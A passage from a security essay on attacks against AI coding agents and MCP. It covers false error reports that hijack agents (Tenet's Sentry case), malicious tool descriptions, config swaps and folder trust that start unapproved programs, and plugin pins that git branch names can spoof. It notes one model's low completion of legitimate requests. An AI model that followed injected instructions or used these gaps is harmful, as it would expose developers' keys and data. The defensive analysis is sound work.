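### What the 85% figure measures

Tenet reports a success rate of 85%, more than 100 agents that acted on false reports, and 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. An attacker could send false reports to any of those organisations, but the attack works only if a developer there has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to deal with errors.

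Accounts differ on how the other two figures relate. The Hacker News describes a test against over 100 organisations with an 85% success rate. Callahan, in *Agentjacking* (2026), attributes the 85% to controlled tests against Claude Code and treats the 100 as a count of agents that acted over several rounds. Hackread likewise reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test code. On this reading, the 100 are all successes, and neither figure comes with a number of attempts. If the 85% were 17 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could be from about 62% to 97%.

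Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI security services, attributes the failed attempts to agents stopping to ask the developer for confirmation. If this is right, the permission prompt prevented those attacks, not the model's own resistance. The evidence is weak, since the other accounts don't mention this.

Tenet has a commercial interest in these results. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company launched its product, which intervenes just before an agent acts, on 17 June with $6 million in initial funding. That was eight days after the date on Tenet's post, in which the company concludes that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. In August, Tenet claimed that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable to a related attack, as Infosecurity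 Magazine reported in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Sentry's acknowledgement is good evidence of the weakness, but it doesn't confirm the success rate.

Tenet's 85% is for a single attack that its researchers had developed for one channel, whereas the Trajectory Labs evaluation averaged results over 72 scenarios. In that evaluation, attacks on three Claude models in Claude Code succeeded in 0.09% of attempts without a reviewing model, but an average can hide a scenario in which attacks succeed far more often.

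This doesn't explain the whole discrepancy. With ten attempts on each of three models, a scenario that worked 85% of the time should have produced about 25 successes, but the evaluation found 2 in total. So either none of the 72 scenarios resembled Tenet's attack closely enough, or the models in the evaluation resist it. Tenet's validation ended on 17 June, before the evaluation in July. Press accounts name the products Tenet tested but not the model versions. The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't show how well the newer models would resist a false error report.

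Tenet's attack is probably also harder to resist than most. Barak Sternberg, a co-founder of Tenet, told TechSpective that the working version of the attack looks like a diagnostic step the agent was already inclined to trust. A developer who asks for a fix wants the agent to find and apply one, so the false report, like the setup notes in the 0DIN demonstration, doesn't appear to conflict with the request.

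Sternberg explains the failure of warnings in a similar way. He thinks the agent treats the fix as a conclusion of its own investigation rather than outside advice, so it never applies an instruction to distrust outside data. Tenet's tests don't establish this explanation, because they recorded only what the agents did. It may instead be difficult for a model to distrust error reports when its task is to act on them.

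The two tests also defined success differently. Tenet's attack succeeded when the agent ran a test program, while an attack in the Trajectory Labs scenarios had to cause irreversible harm. A model might run an unfamiliar program and still refuse to send a private key to a stranger. This refusal would offer little protection, because once the stranger's program is running, it can read and send the key without the model's help.

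### Whether capabilities work for agents

David C of the NCSC accepts that an ordinary confused deputy can be cured but argues that a language model can still be confused. There is good reason to doubt that Hardy's cure would work for agents. It worked for the compiler because a programmer had decided in advance which capability each part of the code would use. The statistics code used the capability for the statistics file, and no customer could change that. An agent instead decides which capability to use at each step, based on a context that can include an attacker's text.

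Suppose a user wants an agent to arrange a delivery, so the agent has one capability to read a contract and another to email the supplier. A sentence planted in the supplier's last message could lead the agent to send the supplier the contract. Both capabilities are genuine and the agent uses each within its limits, but the user never wanted them combined this way. The assumption that rights are separable therefore fails even if the capability tokens work perfectly.

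Formal work also suggests that tokens alone may not be enough. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different. It also gave what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks for programming languages, and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence protected data. Untrusted input can always influence an agent that reads it, whatever form the agent's rights take.

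Capabilities limit the damage even if an attacker deceives the model. An attacker who can write the name of any file into an error report still can't write a capability for it, because capabilities are unforgeable tokens. An agent without a capability for the developer's SSH key can't read the key, however the report is worded, but it can still misuse the capabilities it has. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security vendor Semgrep in favour of capabilities for web agents, accordingly presents them as a way to manage confused deputies, which is a more modest claim than preventing them.

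Much therefore depends on how few capabilities the agent receives. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes to limit an agent to the rights shared by every party that delegated authority to it. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of rights held along this chain, the agent's rights are their intersection:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

The paper claims that this rules out the confused deputy structurally. That holds when the less privileged party is in the chain, as when a junior employee gives a task to an agent with an administrator's rights. But in the Sentry attack, the chain consists of the developer and an agent with all of the developer's rights, so the intersection of their rights is everything the developer can do. The stranger only wrote a report and delegated nothing, so his lack of rights doesn't limit the agent.

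David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. After reading a report from the public, the agent would have only the public's right to submit more reports. This would be safe, but the agent couldn't fix the reported error. A useful limit has to give the agent more than the public's rights, but only those of the developer's rights that the task requires.

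For the Sentry task, the capabilities might be the rights to read the error reports, change the project's files and run its tests. The agent would have no capability for the developer's credentials or for any network address except Sentry's, so it couldn't download the stranger's program. But some repairs require a new package, and an agent with access to a public package registry might install a malicious one. If that package's code ran with only the task's capabilities, it couldn't read the developer's cloud credentials, but it could alter the project's source code, which the developer might later publish. The loss would be much smaller than in Tenet's attack, but it could still be serious.

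To issue such capabilities, a system must determine what the task needs. *CAPMAS* (2026) concerns systems in which several agents pass work to one another. In the simplest arrangement, each agent receives the user's original token, which grants far more rights than the agent needs. *CAPMAS* instead uses macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict but never extend before passing them on, without contacting the issuer. *CAPMAS* acknowledges that macaroons prevent an agent from gaining rights but can't determine which rights a request in ordinary language warrants, so it adds a step that derives those rights from the meaning of the request.

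An error in this step can make the tokens too broad, and it can't be detected from the tokens alone. The step is safer before the agent reads any untrusted text, since an attacker then has no influence on it. But a developer who asks for a fix doesn't yet know which files are involved, and the agent may need more rights after it has read the report. If it then asks for them, the stranger's text can affect the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists trusted context as a key dependency of the methods that base decisions on context.

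More detailed capabilities leave less room for misuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each capability specify the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry date, any required approval, and whether the holder may pass it on. The user's request would be translated into a policy that people can review, though the paper adds that detecting ambiguity during this translation needs more research. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also ties capabilities to a purpose, a specific holder and a set of permitted destinations, and it detects when an agent passes on more authority than it received. It presents these limits as a complement to labels that restrict where data may go, which address cases like the contract more directly.

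Enforcement is also difficult for coding agents. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes signed tokens for agents that work together, but notes that tools must themselves use only system facilities that check capabilities. An online service can check a token before it responds, but a shell command on a developer's laptop runs on an operating system that checks the user's account instead. A token that forbids reading the SSH key therefore does not stop a program from opening the file. Unless the shell is sandboxed, the agent has the kind of mixed system that Hardy warned about, with limited tokens for some tools and the developer's full rights for everything else.

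## What MCP authorisation establishes about a request

Agents usually reach online services through remote MCP servers. MCP's authorisation rules cover who is calling (authentication) and what the caller may do (authorisation). Neither check establishes intent, so a request can pass both even if nobody asked for the action.

SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. In the same session, the agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset. Every credential is valid, narrowly scoped and short-lived, and the record of who delegated authority to whom is complete, but the user only wanted a summary.

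It used to be fairly safe to assume that a user intended any request made under their identity, because the software between the user and the service sent requests in response to the user's actions. A calendar application, for example, sends a delete request when its user presses "delete". With an agent, a model chooses the request, and anything in the model's context can influence the choice.

### A remote call under the July 2026 revision

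Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document in an online file store, and the agent application has never connected to the store's MCP server before. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps for a connection over the web:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a metadata document.
2. The metadata names an authorisation server, which signs users in and issues tokens. The client reads that server's own metadata and records which issuer it expects to hear from.
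3. The client identifies itself, preferably with a web address where its developer publishes a description of the application.
4. The client opens the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves the access. The client's request names the MCP server that the token is for.
5. The authorisation server returns a temporary code through the browser. The client checks the issuer, then exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a secret that it created before step 4, so a stolen code is useless on its own.
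6. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server, and that its scopes (named sets of rights) cover the operation.

Most of these checks stop someone from using a code or token in the wrong place. For example, an attacker who runs an authorisation server might trick the client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The issuer check in step 5 prevents this, but only if the honest server includes its name in the response, which the July revision recommends but does not yet require. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements of this kind and describes them as clarifications of established practice, with no fundamentally new authorisation concepts.

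The user takes part only in step 4. Afterwards the client can make any number of calls with the token, and the server can infer from each one that the user once approved this application for these rights. The server does not check the calls against the user's request, which was to summarise a document.

Some servers don't establish even this much, because authorisation is optional in MCP. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that many implementations omit authentication. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, reports that some servers answer tool calls without verifying who sent them, and describes this as especially serious for servers that run code or reach files.

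### Tokens for one server

To fetch the document, the MCP server may have to call the file store's own API. The protocol forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the client, though that would be simplest. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject any token that was not issued for it and to use a separate token for the service behind it.

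Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives several reasons not to forward a client's token. If services accept each other's tokens, an attacker who compromises one service can use its tokens at the others. A client whose token works directly at the file store could bypass the MCP server's rate limits and monitoring. With forwarded tokens, the file store may also record the wrong source for a request instead of the MCP server that sent it.

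These rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. They don't stop a hijacked agent from combining its own tokens, as in the example of the contract emailed to a supplier, because the agent uses each token with the server it was issued for.

### What the stateless design changed

Until July, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could use a session identifier to link later requests. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the removal of both. Each request now carries the protocol version, client name and client features, so any copy of a server can handle it without sharing a record of the conversation with other copies.

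A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. An attacker who obtains or guesses the handle might try to use someone else's basket, so the guidance requires the server not to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a handle as a name, not a capability, a distinction that Hardy's compiler lacked. A server without authentication can't check who is calling, so the handle works like a password and should expire and be hard to guess.

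Each request must also include the tool's name in a header, where a company's gateway can read it and block the tool. This is useful for tools nobody should call, but when a tool has legitimate uses, the gateway still can't distinguish a requested deletion from an unrequested one. A stateless request contains everything the server needs to carry it out, but not the conversation that contains the reason for it.

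### Local servers

The authorisation flow doesn't apply to a local server that communicates with the client through standard input and output. Under the MCP specification, such a server should take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine it runs on. The client starts the server as an ordinary program with the client's own rights.

With a remote server, the token limits what the server accepts from the agent. A local server's list of tools describes what it offers the model but does not restrict the program itself. The server may offer a single tool for reading files while its process can delete any file the user can. If the program is malicious, it can delete those files without the model calling a tool.

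The guidance recommends, but does not require, running local servers in a sandbox with minimal rights. A client that offers one-click installation must show the full start-up command and get the user's approval.

### Scopes and the missing hint

Suppose the file store's server publishes four scopes: `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` and `files:delete`. Summarising a file requires only `files:read`. If the server's initial refusal includes a hint naming that scope, the client requests only that scope.

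Under the specification, a client that receives no hint should request every scope on the server's published list. According to the guidance, general-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a particular service to choose among its scopes, and the user and the authorisation server can decide during consent. In this example, the user then sees four rights on the consent screen, three of them irrelevant to a summary. If the user approves and the authorisation server grants them all, the agent can share and delete files from then on. If the document contained an injected instruction to share the folder with a stranger and the agent followed it, the server would receive a valid token with a sufficient scope.

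Under the specification, the published list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, and the guidance describes listing every scope as a common mistake. The fallback is reasonable if server developers follow this advice. But a developer who gives little thought to scopes may well omit the hint and publish the full list. Users are also poorly placed to correct the mistake, because they may not know whether the agent needs `files:share` to do what they asked.

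The recommended alternative is to start with few rights and add more as needed. If the user later asks the agent to correct a typo, the server refuses the edit and names the missing scope. The client then requests the scopes it had before together with the new one. After *n* such refusals, the requested set is

*S*ₙ = *S*₀ ∪ *c*₁ ∪ … ∪ *c*ₙ

where *S*₀ is the initial set and each *c* is the set named in one refusal. This prevents the agent from losing a right it still needs, but the set can only grow. Nothing in the procedure drops `files:write` once the typo is fixed.

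Short-lived access tokens limit how long a stolen token works, but the client may also receive a refresh token that lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again. Tabata recommends refresh tokens and incremental scopes for agents that keep working long after the user's first instruction. The longer such an agent runs, the weaker the original approval becomes as evidence that the user wants its next action.

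A scope can also be too coarse even when the client chooses carefully. According to the NSA, a user's grant for GitHub's MCP server could cover reading and writing in all repositories, public and private. A compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository. A separate scope for each repository would have prevented this for any repository the task didn't involve.

### Descriptions that direct the model

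As of August 2026, the official MCP security guidance covers the proxy login flaw, token forwarding, stolen handles, malicious local programs, unsafe web addresses and broad scopes. Developers can fix most of these problems in ordinary code. The guidance has no section on injected instructions or misleading tool descriptions.

The MCP tools specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own initiative. It recommends that a person be able to refuse each call, and that clients show the inputs before sending them and validate results before passing them to the model. These are recommendations, so a client that follows none of them still conforms. The specification doesn't define what validation should look for in text. A server can declare the format of its results, and a client can check them against it, but an injected instruction in a text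 field would pass that check.

The specification is stricter about annotations, which are optional labels that indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or might destroy it. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This requirement doesn't mention the tool's description, although a model relies on the description to decide when and how to use the tool. The specification calls the description "human-readable", but the same page advises developers to put a handle's expiry time there so that the model can see it.

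A tool description takes effect as soon as the harness adds it to the context. An honest server might use it to tell the model to look up a customer's number before requesting a refund. The model should follow this instruction because it is part of how the tool works. A dishonest server can use the same field to make the model include private data in a call, or to change how the model uses another server's tool. In the second case, the model may never call the dishonest server's tool, so no permission prompt for that tool would appear.

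The NSA reports a demonstration in which a user connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval. The malicious server needed no WhatsApp credentials because the agent was entitled to read the messages. It also showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after approval.

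Tool names can also mislead, because they only have to be unique within one server. Two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart, but warns against using the server's name as the prefix, because another server may have the same name. The NSA describes attackers exploiting these name collisions to make an application load their code instead of the intended tool.

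The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that labels from the server can't solve this problem. A post on tool annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. During the original design, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The labels are more useful when a company runs both the client and the server, but the post adds that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed.

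### Access rules written in prompts

A company that wants its analytics agent to use only analytics tools can write this rule in the system prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares such a rule with a proxy, a program between the agent and its MCP servers that removes forbidden tools from the tool list before the model sees it. The proxy also checks each call, in case the model names a tool that was not on its list.

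Uppala built a registry of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks that each tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role. Equal numbers of tasks named the forbidden operation, implied it, claimed special authority, or led up to it with a harmless first request. Uppala showed the models between 71 and 182 tools at a time. In the prompt condition, the system prompt listed every permitted tool and forbade all others.

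| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of the tasks containing such a claim without a rule and 22% with one. In one task, a supposed finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and the model picked the refund tool.

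The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since a model can't use a tool that the proxy withholds and blocks. The other columns probably overstate the danger in normal use, because the test forced the models to call a tool. Uppala also gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let them decline. With the rule in the prompt, Claude Haiku made no tool call in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Llama had the best score in the forced test but called a tool most often in this one, although it may have called permitted tools.

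Claude Haiku's restraint may reflect a general reluctance to use tools, since it completed less than 20% of the 140 legitimate requests in every condition. All three models are small, and larger or newer ones could behave differently. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for any particular failure rate, but it does show that a written rule can affect different models very differently, so a company would have to measure its effect on each one.

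The proxy did not deny any permitted call, and its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds. A server can do part of the proxy's work itself, because the July specification allows it to return only the tools that a caller's scopes permit, but a proxy can apply one policy to many servers.

Both methods enforce roles, which determine what an agent is authorised to do. A payments agent that reads the false finance chief's message in an email still has access to the refund tool, and the proxy would let the call through. Uppala also says that the proxy does not cover malicious tool descriptions. The proxy removes tools the agent has no right to use, but a misleading description of a permitted tool still reaches the model.

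### Whether the protocol or the client is responsible

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argued in January that MCP's own design makes injection worse. They analysed the version of December 2024 and identified three weaknesses:

- Servers declare their own features, and nobody verifies the claims.
- Through a function called sampling, a server can ask the client to run a prompt on its model, and can present the prompt as a message from the user.
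- Results from one server can influence calls to another, because they all reach the same context.

One experiment used 847 attack scenarios, with the same tools connected either through MCP or through direct function calls. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% with direct calls. For attacks that spread from one server to another, the rates were 61.3% and 19.7%.

The size of this effect is doubtful. The paper's summary gives an increase of 23 to 41%, but the smallest difference in its results is 16.6 percentage points. A model also receives only the text that the client assembles, not the protocol itself. The difference presumably depends on how the test client arranged that text, and another client could arrange it differently. The models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024.

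The July revision also deals with part of the criticism. It deprecates sampling, though sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, and servers can now request further input only in reply to a client's call. One server's results can still influence calls to another, because the model still reads the servers' results together.

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension with server certificates, signed messages, origin labels and user approval for data that moves between servers. They report that it reduces the success rate of cross-server attacks to 8.7%. They give the same figure for blocking all data transfers between servers, which lowered task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. In their comparison of isolation levels, asking the user, which they describe as the extension's default, gave an attack success rate of 31.7% and a task completion rate of 87.4%. The paper therefore doesn't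 show that the extension achieves the 8.7% attack rate while keeping task completion high.

The usual reply is that the client should judge intent. The maintainers' post argues similarly that the risk of an email search tool depends on which other tools the session includes, and that a guarantee that a tool can't leak data has to come from network controls or a sandbox. Maloyan and Namiot respond that clients can neglect to judge intent because the protocol doesn't address it. None of the three applications they examined showed users any difference between a server's prompt and their own.

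The maintainers are right that the client has to make the decision, because only the client has both the user's request and the list of connected servers. A file server that receives a deletion request can't determine whether the user wanted it, and a certificate proving the server's identity wouldn't help. Maloyan and Namiot concede that their extension doesn't stop hostile content from a properly certified server.

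But the protocol could carry the information that the decision requires. If the client has a record of what the user asked for, it needs a standard way to send that to the server, and the server needs a way to check it. Labels for untrusted content also need a standard. When the maintainers wrote their post in March, they had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including trust and sensitivity labels that GitHub and OpenAI had developed from gaps found in production. Until such a standard exists, clients and servers from different developers have no common way to exchange this information.

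### Whose identity the agent uses

When an agent deletes a customer record, the service's log may contain the user's name, the agent's name or both. Which names are logged affects how easily someone can investigate the deletion and prevent another.

| Arrangement | What the log can show | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the user's own key or password | The user | Replace the credential, which may interrupt the user's other programs |
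| The agent has its own account | The agent, but not who asked | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone |
| A token records that the agent acts for the user | Both | Cancel this one delegation |

If a coding agent uses a key it finds on a programmer's laptop, nobody can tell from the log whether the programmer or the agent used it. Giving the agent its own account solves this and suits scheduled jobs that no particular person starts. MCP allows for clients that act under their own accounts. But if the account has more rights than some of the people who instruct the agent, the agent can become a confused deputy.

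MCP's ordinary flow for remote servers is close to the third arrangement, since the user approves a token for an identified application. How much of this is logged depends on the services involved. When the MCP server uses its own token at the service behind it, that service's logs may identify only the MCP server unless the token also names the user. A broad scope also makes the logs less informative. According to the guidance, a single all-purpose scope hides what the user intended with each operation, and revoking a token with that scope disrupts everything that depends on it.

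Even the application's identity can be uncertain on a desktop computer. A published description proves that a developer controls a web address, but not which program on the user's machine is waiting for the login code. A malicious local program can therefore present a well-known application's description. If the user recognises the name and approves the request, the code goes to the attacker.

SC Media reports that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group to which Kale belongs, published a framework in April 2026 with signed agent descriptions and tokens that preserve the chain of delegation. These would help an investigator reconstruct who authorised an agent and through which intermediaries. The investigator still could not tell whether anyone requested the deletion unless the record also included the user's request.

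In large organisations, the person named on the token may not have approved the connection. Anthropic offers a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, and employees then receive access through their existing groups when they first log in. The organisation can manage access centrally, and employees avoid a consent screen they might not understand. The resulting token is evidence of the organisation's policy, so it is even weaker evidence of what the employee wanted from a particular call.

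### Tying authorisation to the request

Several proposals try to add the missing check on intent. Kale suggests a signed digest. When the user makes a request, the software around the model computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the request and the operation it calls for, signs the hash, and sends it with every tool call. The tool refuses a call if the signature is invalid or the declared operation differs from the one it is about to perform.

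In the PDF example, the declared operation would be a summary, so the tool for changing email addresses would refuse. The fingerprint proves only that nobody altered the request. As with the tokens in *CAPMAS*, something still has to translate the request into a permitted operation. Kale assigns this task to the surrounding software, not the model, but doesn't explain how the software would interpret an open-ended request.

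He also recommends splitting risky operations between two tools, one that prepares a draft and one that checks the session before carrying out the operation. An attacker who controls the agent could call both, so the second tool's check has to depend on something the agent can't supply, such as a person's approval.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, work out the translation in more detail. A gateway derives an intent certificate from the user's own message, never from documents, tool results or the model's earlier output. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of operation, the data they may touch and the effects they may have. The gateway hides the tools it rules out and checks the contents of every remaining call. The central rule is

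*P*ₛₑₛₛᵢₒₙ(*u*) ⪯ *P*ₛₜₐₜᵢ꜀(*a*)

where *u* is the user's request, *a* is the application, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The permissions for a session can be narrower than the application's standing permissions, but never wider.

For example, an application may have scopes for reading and exporting records because some of its tasks require both. If the user asks to see this month's records, the certificate allows reading them and the gateway hides the export tool. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a call with the amount 2350 fails. If the user asks to find duplicates and delete one they select, the request gets two certificates, and the gateway issues the deletion certificate only after the user chooses a record.

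Under this rule, a bad certificate can't give the agent more than its standing permissions, but it may still allow something the user didn't request. If the gateway wrongly treats "show me the records" as permission to export them, the export goes through, provided the application has that scope and no other control stops it.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on synthetic tasks. With correct certificates supplied in advance, their combined measure of excess access fell from 1 to 0. In 306 complete trials with language models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but their measure of unsafe authority that the system accepted ranged from 9% to 27%, all of it in drafts that never ran. They rightly count these drafts as a weakness, since a tired reviewer might approve one. A stricter way of producing certificates removed the unsafe drafts but made the system substantially less useful. They conclude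 that certificate precision is the main remaining problem.

That problem is harder for coding agents than for record systems. A request to show this month's records specifies the operation and the data, but a request to fix the unresolved errors, as in the Sentry attack, specifies neither the files nor the commands. A certificate broad enough for the repair might also allow the command in the false report. With a narrower certificate, the user would have to approve each further command, including one written by a stranger.

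## When an approved tool or configuration changes

A harness often runs a tool months after the user approved it, and the tool can change in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program relies on an earlier check even though the thing it checked may have changed since. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* applies the term to coding agents, where the check is the user's approval and the use is the harness starting a program. Every session after the first relies on that earlier approval.

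Tool descriptions, project settings, plugins and the packages they depend on can all change after a user approves them, without any action by the user. The stable-object assumption, that what someone approved is what later runs, is therefore a poor fit for agents.

### What the approval attaches to

Whether a change leads to a new prompt depends on what the harness recorded when the user said yes.

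| Approval attaches to | What the harness compares later | What can change without a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A name | The label in a configuration file | The program or address behind the label |
| A publisher | A web address or signing key | Anything the publisher releases |
| Exact content | A hash of the approved files | Anything outside the hashed files |
| A folder | The path on the disk | Any file that arrives in the folder |

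For exact content, the harness stores a hash *H*(*c*) of the approved content *c* and later accepts content *c*′ only if *H*(*c*′) = *H*(*c*). This is the strictest of the four, but it isn't the safest in every respect, because a faulty version keeps running until somebody approves the security fix. Trust in a publisher lets the fix in without a new approval.

### A remote server with new descriptions

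When a user connects an agent to a remote MCP server, the approval applies to the server's address, and so to whoever runs the server. The client fetches the tool descriptions from that address and may later receive different ones. In the WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA describes, the malicious server changed its tool description in this way.

Servers also change for benign reasons. *MCP Servers Change Under You* (Dubey, 2026), which draws on experience at a web agency that runs much of its work through MCP, describes how descriptions and input formats change and tools disappear while the agent continues as if nothing had changed. A client could hash each description and prompt the user whenever the hash changes, but most of these prompts would concern routine edits. To find the rare hostile edit, the user would have to read technical text written for a model.

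SoftwareSeni's *Claude Code as an Attack Vector* recommends signing tool descriptions so that any later change shows up as a mismatch. This works if the signer is someone other than the server's operator, such as a company's own reviewer. If the operator signs the descriptions, a dishonest operator can also sign a changed version, and the client will detect the change only if it compares the new version with the approved one.

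Neither a hash nor a signature covers the server's code, so an operator can start copying the data that agents send without changing any description. The user cannot inspect a program on someone else's machine, so approving a remote server always involves trusting its operator.

### Two findings about project settings

A software project can include a file that lists the MCP servers its contributors use. For a local server, the file contains the command that starts it, so anyone who can edit the file can choose a program that runs on other developers' machines. Check Point Research makes the same point about Claude Code's project settings, which any contributor with commit access can modify.

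Belt, in *MCP Config Swap*, found that Claude Code stored only the server's name when a user approved an MCP server. The first prompt showed the command, but later sessions compared only the name. If a contributor kept the name and replaced the command, the new program started without a prompt. Belt confirmed this in versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), by Kev Breen, reports that trusting a folder in Claude Code also covers files added to it later. For example, the maintainer of an open-source project trusts the project's folder when Claude Code first asks. Months later, the maintainer switches to a stranger's branch to review a proposed change, and the branch contains a new server file. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, it starts the program named in that file with the maintainer's rights, before they type anything and even if they haven't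 signed in.

Breen reports that no further prompt appeared, but Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for project servers. An earlier approval of all the project's servers could explain the difference, since, according to Belt, it also covers servers added later. Anthropic told Breen that the behavior was "working as designed" and that trust in a folder covers the project's configuration and anything later checked out into the folder, including other branches. It had given Belt a similar answer, that someone who can change a project's configuration already has significant trust within the project. This is true of a contributor whose change has been merged, but the stranger in Breen's report had only proposed a change.

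OpenAI and Google take the same position as Anthropic. Mindgard reported the same behavior in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three companies closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability. In Codex, the project's configuration can also influence the sandbox mode and the approval policy, so a changed file could loosen these guardrails as well as start a program.

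### Whether trust in a folder should cover later changes

The vendors have a reasonable case. Developers open a project to run its code, and its build scripts and tests already run with the developer's rights. A contributor who can slip a hostile command into the server file could as easily put one in a test. A prompt about that one file would block only one of many routes and might lead users to think the others were safe. Projects also review new code before merging it. OpenAI added that repeated questions tire users, and that several tools in one project might each ask about the same change.

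But the maintainer in Breen's example opened the branch to decide whether to trust its code. Someone can read a hostile test in an editor without running it, but opening the agent was enough to run the program in the server file. The program ran before the review started, so the review couldn't have prevented it. Mindgard adds that the approval remains in place even as the people who can commit to a project change over the years, and that the trust dialog doesn't tell users they are approving every future commit.

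The dialog's wording weakens the claim that users agreed to this. According to Adversa AI, Claude Code's dialog used to warn about MCP servers in the project and offer to continue without them, but version 2.1 replaced it with a general safety question that doesn't mention MCP. According to Anthropic's more recent documentation, a cloned repository cannot approve its own servers until the user trusts the folder. Because the restriction ends at that point, it doesn't help Breen's maintainer.

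Anthropic also compared its design with workspace trust in Microsoft's VS Code editor, where newly checked-out files don't trigger another trust prompt. The comparison is fair for folders. For MCP servers, however, VS Code requires the user to confirm trust again when a server's configuration changes, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Mindgard.

Anthropic has treated a stranger's configuration file as a security problem in a related product, Claude Code Action, which runs the agent automatically on GitHub pull requests. Rapid7 describes how a malicious server configuration file in a pull request could run code there and steal the workflow's keys. Version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring the configuration from the branch that the pull request would merge into. The cases differ in that the action enabled every project server automatically and nobody had looked at a trust dialog.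 But a stranger writes the file in both cases, and the fix works without prompting the user. A harness on a laptop could likewise ignore configuration from unmerged branches, though this would inconvenience developers who want to test a configuration change.

The vendors' argument is therefore much stronger for merged changes than for a branch under review. Breen concedes that Anthropic is right under its own threat model but objects to that threat model.

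### A pinned version that nobody verified

Plugins extend a coding agent with new commands, instructions and servers. A marketplace can stop a reviewed plugin from changing by pinning it to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of its code. The approval then applies only to that exact content, which should have avoided the problems with approving a name or folder.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot without checking that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the version-control system git allows a branch to have a name that looks like a commit hash, and uses the branch when both exist. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the pin lead to different code, while the agent reported a correct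 installation. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result. The remedy is to compare the downloaded code's actual hash with the pin and abort the installation if they differ.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the swapped code reaches an installed plugin when the marketplace moves the pin to a newer version. The attacker must have published the plugin or taken over its repository. AIR had earlier built a malicious skill that reached more than 26,000 agents. It had also found 925 skills in use whose repositories attackers had taken over from the original maintainers.

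The version that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also requires the service hosting the plugin to allow branch names that look like hashes. GitHub forbids them, while Bitbucket and privately run servers allow them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this protection, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. If most plugins are on GitHub, far fewer agents were open to this attack than the millions AIR describes. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter, and says their users were not affected. It demonstrated working attacks but reported no theft by this route.

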